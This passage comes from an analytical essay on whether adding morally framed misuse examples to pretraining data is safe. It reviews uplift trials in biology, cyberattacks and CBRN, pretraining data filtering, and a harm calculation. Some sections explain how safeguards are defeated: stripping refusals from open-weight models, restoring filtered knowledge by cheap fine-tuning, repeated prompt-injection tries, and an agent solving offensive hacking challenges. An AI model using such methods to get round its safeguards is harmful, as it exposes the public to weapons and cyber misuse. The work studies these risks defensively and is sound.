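Neutral text paired with misuse examples has some of this structure. If a developer added worked examples of fraud, each with a moral frame, to half the pages on telephony, the corpus would contain matched pages that differed only in the fraud and its frame. By Clarke's reasoning, the model would then connect the steps of the fraud with the frame more than with telephony. That could help honest engineers, because the model would not respond warily to every question about telephones. It could also strengthen the link between a moral preface and the steps that follow it.

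However, the analogy has important limits. Clarke's poisoned examples show an assistant behaving badly, while a misuse example describes and condemns someone else's bad conduct, so there may be no bad trait for the plain pages to strengthen. The effect also needs a consistent cue, which varied frames might not supply. In one of Clarke's experiments, the effect vanished when the researchers removed the cue. The language-model experiments all involved fine-tuning small models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

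The comparison with Balcells Obeso's data is weaker still. That data came from a search designed to make it look harmless, whereas a worked misuse example looks harmful, and the screen would probably flag it. In both cases, though, approving each example by reading it would not establish what a model learns from the whole corpus, so the developer would have to train a model on the corpus and test it with many different cues.

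### Willingness and ability

All this evidence concerns what models tend to do. Inoculation prompting appeals to developers because it leaves skills intact. Wichers's group trained a model entirely on code that cheated on its tests, and with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Tan and colleagues distinguish their method from unlearning because knowledge and tendencies from the inoculated data can still leak into the model. Token Inoculation also left the hazardous knowledge in place.

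So a moral frame can affect a model's willingness, the chance that it gives a harmful answer it is able to give. Willingness matters a great deal when people use a model through a company's website. If the frame's wording is varied and post-training reinforces it, such a model could plausibly refuse more fraudsters, but it might not do the right thing instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models seldom learned to correct a user's false claim, even though the method aims to suppress the habit of agreeing with such claims. Similarly, a model that has stopped helping fraudsters may still fail to warn a user who describes a suspicious call.

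A moral frame does not remove a model's ability to give the steps. Anyone can still get them by finding a prompt that the frame does not cover, or by downloading the model and training the frame away. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable as a claim about how a model usually responds, but wrong about what a determined user can get from it. How much harm such a user could then do depends on how much the steps add to what the user could have found without them.

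## How much uplift a misuse example adds

Premise 5 is that worked misuse examples add little uplift. Nobody has published a measurement of how much uplift a model gains from training on such examples, but researchers have run several trials of the uplift that whole models give people. Chatbots from 2025 helped novices a great deal with biology problems at a computer and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Those results are becoming outdated, and they are too imprecise to show that an example is harmless. The premise is plausible for caller ID fraud, but a developer could not safely assume it for weapons that might kill thousands of people.

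### Measuring uplift

Let p₀ be a person's chance of completing a harmful task with everything available except the model, and p₁ the chance with the model as well. The uplift is p₁ − p₀. Researchers often report the ratio p₁ / p₀ instead, which doesn't show the size of the change. The ratio is 2 for both a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80%, but the uplift is 1 percentage point in the first case and 40 in the second.

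If p₂ is the chance of success with a model whose training text also contained worked misuse examples, the examples add p₂ − p₁. The published trials compare p₁ with p₀, or one existing model with another, so they give only indirect evidence of what the examples add. If a whole model adds little, no single part of its training text is likely to have added much, but we can't infer from this what a new passage would add to a more capable model.

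How much uplift a misuse example adds also depends on the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, counts only what a model adds to public tools such as a search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, uses another model as the baseline. It describes a small trial of whether novices planned better with Reflection's Beam model than with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The result was not statistically significant.

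An existing model is a reasonable baseline for a company deciding whether to release a new one, because people can use the existing model anyway. But if five releases in a row each raised the chance of successful misuse by a fifth, the chance would end up about 2.5 times as high, even though each increase looked modest. A developer who added misuse examples in batches, and compared each batch only with the corpus before it, could underestimate the total uplift in the same way.

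Tests of a model's knowledge don't measure uplift. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, which requires asking the right questions, recognising mistakes in the answers and carrying out the procedures correctly.

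### Biology in the laboratory and at the computer

The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work, without instruction, on five laboratory tasks, three of which made up the core sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety classifiers were off.

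Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large drop in success and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

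The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before giving up or running out of time, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

One reading of this trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. If so, a worked example in a corpus would do little for a novice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans cast doubt on that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the conversations and notebooks from one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI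 had requested the right materials but only 12 of them finished, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked.

If only those 29 count, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The reanalysis makes the original result a poor guide to current models, but it doesn't prove that better models would produce more uplift, because the participants who went wrong early might have failed later anyway. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience,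 not on a trial.

The benefit was much clearer for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

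The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so much of the gain may have come from people passing on the model's answer, which makes this trial closer to a knowledge test than the laboratory trial was. The written questions also went to only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials that recruit only novices could therefore miss the people a model helps most.

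Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants, most with a little relevant education, write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. Some used an unreleased model and others used only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used. The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

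Only the radiological plans met that standard for material uplift, although the experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 69% of cases for chemistry and 68% for radiology. Good instructions can evidently leave other obstacles in place. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked.

After the trial, the developers added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated their content filter. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest. This supports the idea that later training and filters can reduce the help people get from a model, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the filter.

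### Cyberattacks and the speed of change

RAND ran a similar cybersecurity trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, it gave 157 participants practice challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. Uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

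Novices gained most on the opening questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a case study of a novice's entry into hacking competitions, Schachner (2026) similarly found that AI helped by providing overview, structure and guidance, all of which a worked misuse example would also provide.

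Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. The same models without refusals might have given more help.

These findings were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models execute commands themselves. With models available in April 2026 and simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The test had no human comparison group, so it was not an uplift trial, and no one was defending the target systems. Still, a person who had failed with a chatbot in 2025 could now leave most of the work to an agent,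 and newer models are even more capable.

When an agent can already carry out an ordinary attack, a written example of that attack adds little to its ability. The agent's willingness to attack then matters much more, and moral framing is supposed to change that willingness.

### Whether the model could work it out anyway

Supporters of premise 5 can argue that the facts in a misuse example are already public, or that a capable model could infer them from neutral text. Research on how models combine scattered facts gives the second claim some support.

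In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without any written reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns, but it showed that a model can sometimes infer a fact that has been deleted from its training corpus.

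Later that year, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts and asked questions that required both. The models could answer when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they could succeed if the two facts had appeared together in training, but they did no better than chance if the facts had come from different documents. A worked misuse example puts the facts together in one document, so it might help a model where inference across documents had failed.

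That limit matters less for today's leading models, which commonly reason in writing before they answer. The 2026 toy experiment with invented drugs is consistent with Treutlein's results, since the model still gave some harmful answers after its makers had deleted every harmful sentence. Many worked examples therefore probably add little that a strong model could not work out itself. They might add a good deal for small models, which are the easiest to download and alter.

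But this defence of premise 5 weakens premise 3, because a model that can infer the steps may not need to read them to recognise a disguised request.

### Why public facts can still help when someone arranges them

The steps of a misuse may all be public but scattered across different books and mixed with errors and irrelevant detail. A person then has to select the relevant facts, see how they serve a harmful aim and arrange them into a coherent plan. If a model reduces the time, skill or judgment this takes, Gupta and colleagues count that as part of uplift.

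In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic made a similar distinction when it had specialists rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the help added nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A basic synthesis of the published record, such as a junior specialist might produce, scores 1, so public information can count as uplift once someone has organised it.

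In the laboratory trial, both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and the internet, so the raw information was available to them. Many participants with AI still chose approaches that could not work. An accurate worked example would have shown them which approach to use.

Checking the steps of a misuse example also adds uplift, because it removes errors that would otherwise have held a novice back. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 made mistakes such as estimates that were wrong by an order of magnitude, and that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of them. An inaccurate example would give less uplift, but few developers would want to add false technical statements to a corpus.

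The steps could also reach people without passing through a model. Some developers publish their corpora so others can inspect or train on them. Anyone could search such a corpus for the worked examples, and standard moral wording would make them easier to find. Another developer could delete the framing and train on the rest. A model's refusals wouldn't prevent either. A company that keeps its corpus private avoids the problem unless someone leaks or steals it, but outside researchers then can't check what it has added.

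A single page about caller ID fraud would add hardly any uplift. A collection covering thousands of technical subjects, each with an organised account of its misuse, might have no equivalent on the open web. Judging each page separately would miss any uplift that comes from the collection as a whole.

### How much extra usefulness would cancel the benefit

Suppose moral framing makes a model refuse more often, but the worked steps make it more useful when it complies. An illustrative calculation shows where the two effects cancel, but it does not estimate any real model's harm.

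For a given number of harmful requests of equal severity, expected harm is proportional to

H = a × u,

where a is the share of requests that the model meets and u is the usefulness of its help, meaning the average uplift from a request it meets. If the developer's changes take a from a₀ to a₁ and u from u₀ to u₁, expected harm falls only when

u₁ / u₀ < a₀ / a₁.

*Safety Pretraining* provides values for a. The attack success rate was 38.8% for raw web text and 20.0% for the corpus with moral education, so usefulness could rise to 38.8 / 20.0 = 1.94 times its original level before the gain disappeared. The moral education step alone took the rate from 25.1% to 20.0%, so the limit for that step is only 1.26.

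Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability a, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰.

| Case | Before | After | Limit on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, all changes | 38.8% | 20.0% | 1.94 |
| One try, moral education step | 25.1% | 20.0% | 1.26 |
| Ten tries, all changes | 99.3% | 89.3% | 1.11 |
| Ten tries, moral education step | 94.4% | 89.3% | 1.06 |
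| Refusals stripped from the model | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The limit falls with ten tries because both models nearly always comply at least once. It would fall much less for a well-defended model. If framing cut the success rate of a single try from 2% to 1%, the limit would be 2 for one try and 1.91 for ten.

Real tries are not independent. A model may refuse the same request every time, so repeating it achieves nothing, or an attacker may learn from each refusal and do better than the formula predicts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards. That is a different test from asking harmful questions, but it shows why a single-try success rate can mislead.

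The last row of the table applies to open-weight models. If someone removes the refusals, the model complies with every request whatever its corpus contained, so any rise in usefulness is a net loss. If a quarter of harmful requests went to copies without refusals and the rest to intact ones, the limit for one try and all the changes would be (0.75 × 0.388 + 0.25) / (0.75 × 0.200 + 0.25), or about 1.35.

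These limits are stricter than they seem, because u measures uplift, not a criminal's total ability. A criminal might succeed 5% of the time alone, 6% with a model trained on neutral text and 7% with a model trained on worked examples. The examples would raise the chance of success by only a sixth, from 6% to 7%, but they would double the uplift, from one percentage point to two. A doubling exceeds every limit in the table.

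The calculation has several limitations. The success rates come from general collections of harmful requests, not weapons-related ones, which a model might refuse much more or less often. They also come from small models tested after further training on mathematics, and the changes that lowered the success rates removed harmful detail instead of adding it. The formula also treats all requests as equally dangerous, so a model that refused careless amateurs but still helped a few competent criminals would have a lower value of a without doing much less harm.

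Checking u in a trial with human participants would be very hard. Detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 7.2% would take about 6,700 participants per group, at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding the effect. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group. For dangerous laboratory subjects, a developer will probably have to rely on expert judgment or on experiments in a harmless subject, and neither is likely to be precise enough to distinguish a 1.1-fold increase from a 1.3-fold one.

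### Fraud, cyberattacks and weapons

Severity multiplies harm both before and after the change, so it does not affect the break-even point. Greater severity does make a wrong estimate more harmful.

For fraud, the harm from a small mistake is bearable. Europol estimates that caller ID spoofing causes losses of EUR 850 million a year, so a rise of a tenth of one per cent would add EUR 850,000. That would hurt the victims, but phone networks and banks face such fraud constantly and can adapt. Bengio and colleagues caution in their 2026 report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-assisted scams are remains limited, so a small rise could easily go unnoticed. Premise 5 is still reasonable here because tools for hire are already on the market.

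Examples of cyberattacks vary much more in the uplift they add. An example that attacks a known flaw, already fixed by careful organisations, adds little when an agent can write and run the attack on demand. An example that exposes an unfixed flaw in widely used software could do serious damage until someone fixes it. AI may also help defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, though their challenges left that out. A developer could accept premise 5 for much routine hacking without accepting it for every cyberattack example.

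For mass-casualty weapons, even a tiny error in estimating uplift matters. If a passage raised the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 100,000, it would cause one more death on average, and no trial of any practical size could detect the change. A developer might add thousands of such passages.

Companies already treat uncertainty about uplift as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic finds it difficult to say whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and protects the model as though it could. Anthropic says that another of its models, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor biological capabilities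 that the actor "could not find anywhere else".

These are a developer's judgments about its own products, and the experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed, with one of three chemistry specialists giving it a 0. But the judgments count against the claim that everything dangerous is public anyway. One more example may add nothing to a model this capable, but the same text could still help a weaker open-weight model or a person who reads the corpus. For subjects where even a very small rise in risk is unacceptable, adding worked examples is hard to defend, and a developer has reason to ask whether some of the neutral text should be in the corpus at all.

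## Leaving hazardous text out of the corpus

Premise 6 is that no safer measure works as well as adding worked misuse examples. The most direct alternative is to filter out hazardous text before pretraining so that the model never learns it. For specialised subjects such as weapons biology, filtering can remove much of the targeted knowledge with little damage to other abilities, and it is much harder to undo than safeguards that developers add later. However, in the published cases, someone who has the missing text may be able to restore the knowledge with less than $100 of computing. Filtering has also done much less to limit hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill, and it could delete the pages that the proposal aims to improve.

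### How a filter decides

A filter scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter misses fewer hazardous documents but removes more harmless ones. Recall, R, is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision, P, is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is 1 for a perfect filter.

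High precision is difficult because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would remove 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 9%. On a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of 99%. The harmless pages it is most likely to remove are those that resemble hazardous ones, such as pages on vaccines or ordinary virology.

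*Deep Ignorance* filtered documents in two stages to reduce the computation needed for scoring. A language model first compiled a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks. A small classifier then scored the rest, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model on the corpus. The researchers also tried removing every document the list caught. In the last part of pretraining, this removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% when the classifier made the final decision. The classifier therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have removed.

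A filter can score well in tests and still work poorly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, with an F1 score of 0.96 on test documents generated by a language model. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, and the researchers chose it because the large one was too expensive to run on a whole corpus.

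The researchers also used the large model to recheck what the small one had flagged. The combined filter should have been better, but a model pretrained on the resulting corpus showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents. A developer therefore has to pretrain a model on the filtered corpus to find out whether the filter works, which is expensive.

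A filter can also score individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long, useful page contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter must either remove the page or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Their token classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They compared the two kinds of filter by removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens in a corpus and training models with 521 million parameters on the rest. When both filters reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering consistently preserved more knowledge of biology.

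### Models that never learned the biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge by proxy, using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

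The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original test, where guessing would give 25%. On the version with separate answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, lowered scores somewhat further. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

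The advantage of filtering was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-training safeguards had. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking.

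Filtering still does some good when someone has removed a model's refusals, which is a large advantage over moral framing. In the formula H = a × u, framing lowers a, the model's compliance, while filtering lowers u, the usefulness of its help.

The filtered models had a serious weakness, however, because they could still use the missing facts when a person or a search tool supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no defense the researchers tried resisted the attack when it was combined with fine-tuning.

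The researchers argue that someone with a search tool could read the results directly, so the model would probably add little uplift. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract. It is less convincing for someone who can find the papers but can't understand or combine them.

The same weakness can be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company could filter the corpus and then connect the model to a database of the missing material only for users it trusts, such as virologists with a confirmed employer. If the corpus included a worked misuse example, the company could not limit access this way, because the knowledge would be in the model that everyone uses.

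*Deep Ignorance* reports a failed experiment in which the researchers had a model rewrite the hazardous documents to make them false. They hoped that training filtered models on these documents would make retraining harder still, but it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If even false text can have this effect, accurate steps in a misuse example would probably restore more of what a filter had removed.

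The study also suggests how to reconcile the conflicting evidence on premise 2. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on the safest pages became more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas filtering out biology worked. The researchers speculate that exposure helps with propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, which don't depend on precise facts. Knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't easily acquire it without seeing them. The researchers also attacked models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

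If they are right, developers don't have to choose between filtering and moral framing. Developers could remove the steps for causing a harm and still include accounts of the harm itself. This would combine filtering with the victim version and leave no role for the worked version.

### Bigger models and finer filters

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only knowledge beyond guessing:

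(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

By the same measure, two thirds of the knowledge remained. Scores did not drop significantly for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology, the two subjects whose scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much a filter would remove from a leading model. Chen's team also left open, for later work, how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

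Rathi and Radford measured how the effect changes with model size, using medicine as the proxy domain. They express the damage as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. A developer who spent $7,000 on training with token removal would get a model about as good at predicting medical text as a $1 model trained on everything. With document filtering, the same $7,000 would match an unfiltered model costing about $230.

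Both slowdowns grew with the size of the model. This is encouraging, because a filter is little use if it works only on models too small to be dangerous. But the measure favours token filtering, because that method directly blocks training on the tokens used to calculate the loss. The gap was narrower on medical exams, where both kinds of filtering left models close to chance. In free conversation, token filtering did far more damage, and one filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

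Such a filter's effectiveness depends on its definition of the subject. Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical knowledge, so it would leave in a passage that improves a model's medical ability without containing any. They found that filtering is sensitive to labelling errors, though a developer with a poor classifier and enough computing power can compensate by lowering the threshold, which also removes more good text. A classifier would also have more trouble with caller ID fraud than with medicine, because it lacks medicine's distinctive vocabulary.

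### The price of putting the knowledge back

When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-authored it, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training (University of Oxford, 2025). Later work from the same institute makes this claim look too strong.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly, and someone might misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training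 data.

Filtering out viral proteins mainly weakened predictions about those proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation between predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best, and there was hardly any for some other families.

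A narrow filter had much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data) raised it by 0.161. The broad filter removed about 42 times as much data for about 1.6 times the effect, so a developer worried about losing good text might reasonably prefer the narrow one.

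The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, which restored almost all the lost performance. The computing cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and, at the same price per calculation, about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. These figures exclude the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases.

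Recovery took more resources as models grew, so the resources needed might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The evidence is mixed, though. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share fell as language models grew. Maiwald's team also had the budget for only one training run per model, so the trend could partly reflect chance.

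Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* reported about 17 hours of fine-tuning on two high-end chips. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the total for four separate runs and estimate that the longest kind of run took close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170. The estimate also assumes that 10,000 steps are enough to restore the knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models resisted up to that point, so an attacker might need a longer and more expensive run.

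None of this changes the conclusion much, because $170 or even $1,000 would not stop a serious attacker. *Deep Ignorance* had already conceded that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more, and expected the obstacle to be the data instead. Making the WMDP collections of documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and the researchers think a set good enough for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. The two studies are compatible because restoring filtered knowledge is cheap once an attacker has the right text, but getting that text may be expensive.

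A large collection of worked misuse examples, accurate and organised by subject, is close to what an attacker would need to retrain a filtered model. Besides adding knowledge to the developer's own model, such a collection could weaken other developers' filters if it were published. The researchers who built the biology filter did not release the text they had filtered out.

Retraining a model also takes skill, though this obstacle is probably shrinking. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but doesn't block it, and that getting around filtering has historically taken time and skill. In one case it cites, researchers partly restored the abilities that developers had filtered out of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation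 Models*, also regard open-weight models as the greater danger. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent such retraining until someone steals the model, so filtering is more durable there than these prices suggest.

### What developers remove in practice

Developers already commonly filter pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models whose developers do this. Filtering has been the preferred safeguard for biological models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

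OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it had filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). Companies rarely give more detail. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive reasons and because of possible copyright claims. She and her colleagues reviewed the companies' published statements and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked. Anthropic's study gives results from an experiment, but it doesn't describe how the company trains its released models.

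Moonshot disclosed more when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said it didn't want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It also trained a version without these cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, with two other open models for comparison.

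| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. They also put the model behind DeepSeek's, which may matter most for Moonshot's stated aim, since an attacker would presumably choose the strongest open model. But the score without the cuts was 57.2 points above K3's, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, leaving about five sixths of the improvement in hacking.

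Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot thinks the model learned to hack during later training, without anyone intending it, from security material mixed into general data and from security tasks among the many it practised on. Maier also describes the new model as a further-trained K3 built on the same base. If so, the model still had whatever the base had learned about security in its original pretraining, and the cuts affected only what came afterwards. The result is therefore a poor guide to what filtering from the start would achieve.

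Even so, filtering from the start would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. A question about a particular virus may depend on a fact that appears in a few papers and can't be worked out by general reasoning. Finding a flaw in a program depends mostly on understanding the program, and developers have to teach that skill to build a good coding assistant. Moonshot argues that openly available models also help defenders, including organisations with old software that nobody else examines. Stricter filtering would reduce that help.

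The Kimi result gives some support to premise 5 for routine hacking. If removing attack material changes a strong model's ability so little, adding some more examples probably changes it little too. The result also makes filtering a weaker alternative to the proposal in this subject, because the model keeps most of its ability to attack. But post-training and the victim version are also alternatives, and neither requires adding the steps.

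### What a filter does to a page with a misuse example

Filtering conflicts with the proposal when both cover the same subject. Under the two-term rule from *Deep Ignorance*, an ordinary virology page that contains only one term on the filter's list stays in the corpus. If a developer attaches a worked example of misuse that adds several more terms, the page goes to the classifier, which probably gives it a high score, and the filter deletes all of it. The developer loses the example, the moral framing and a useful page that the filter would otherwise have kept. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it follows from how document filters work.

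A filter for hazardous knowledge would probably still remove the page despite its moral framing, because it screens for what a text contains, and a condemnation leaves the steps unchanged. A more sophisticated classifier might learn to accept condemned examples, but then anyone could get harmful text past the filter by adding a condemnation.

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep hazardous text. One method Chen and colleagues tested scores a document by the density of hazardous names in it. Suppose a misuse example contains ten of them. Their density is 5% on a page of 200 words but 0.2% in a chapter of 5,000 words, so the filter might let the chapter through with the steps intact. The same example could therefore get a short page removed but survive in a long chapter, and both decisions would be wrong.

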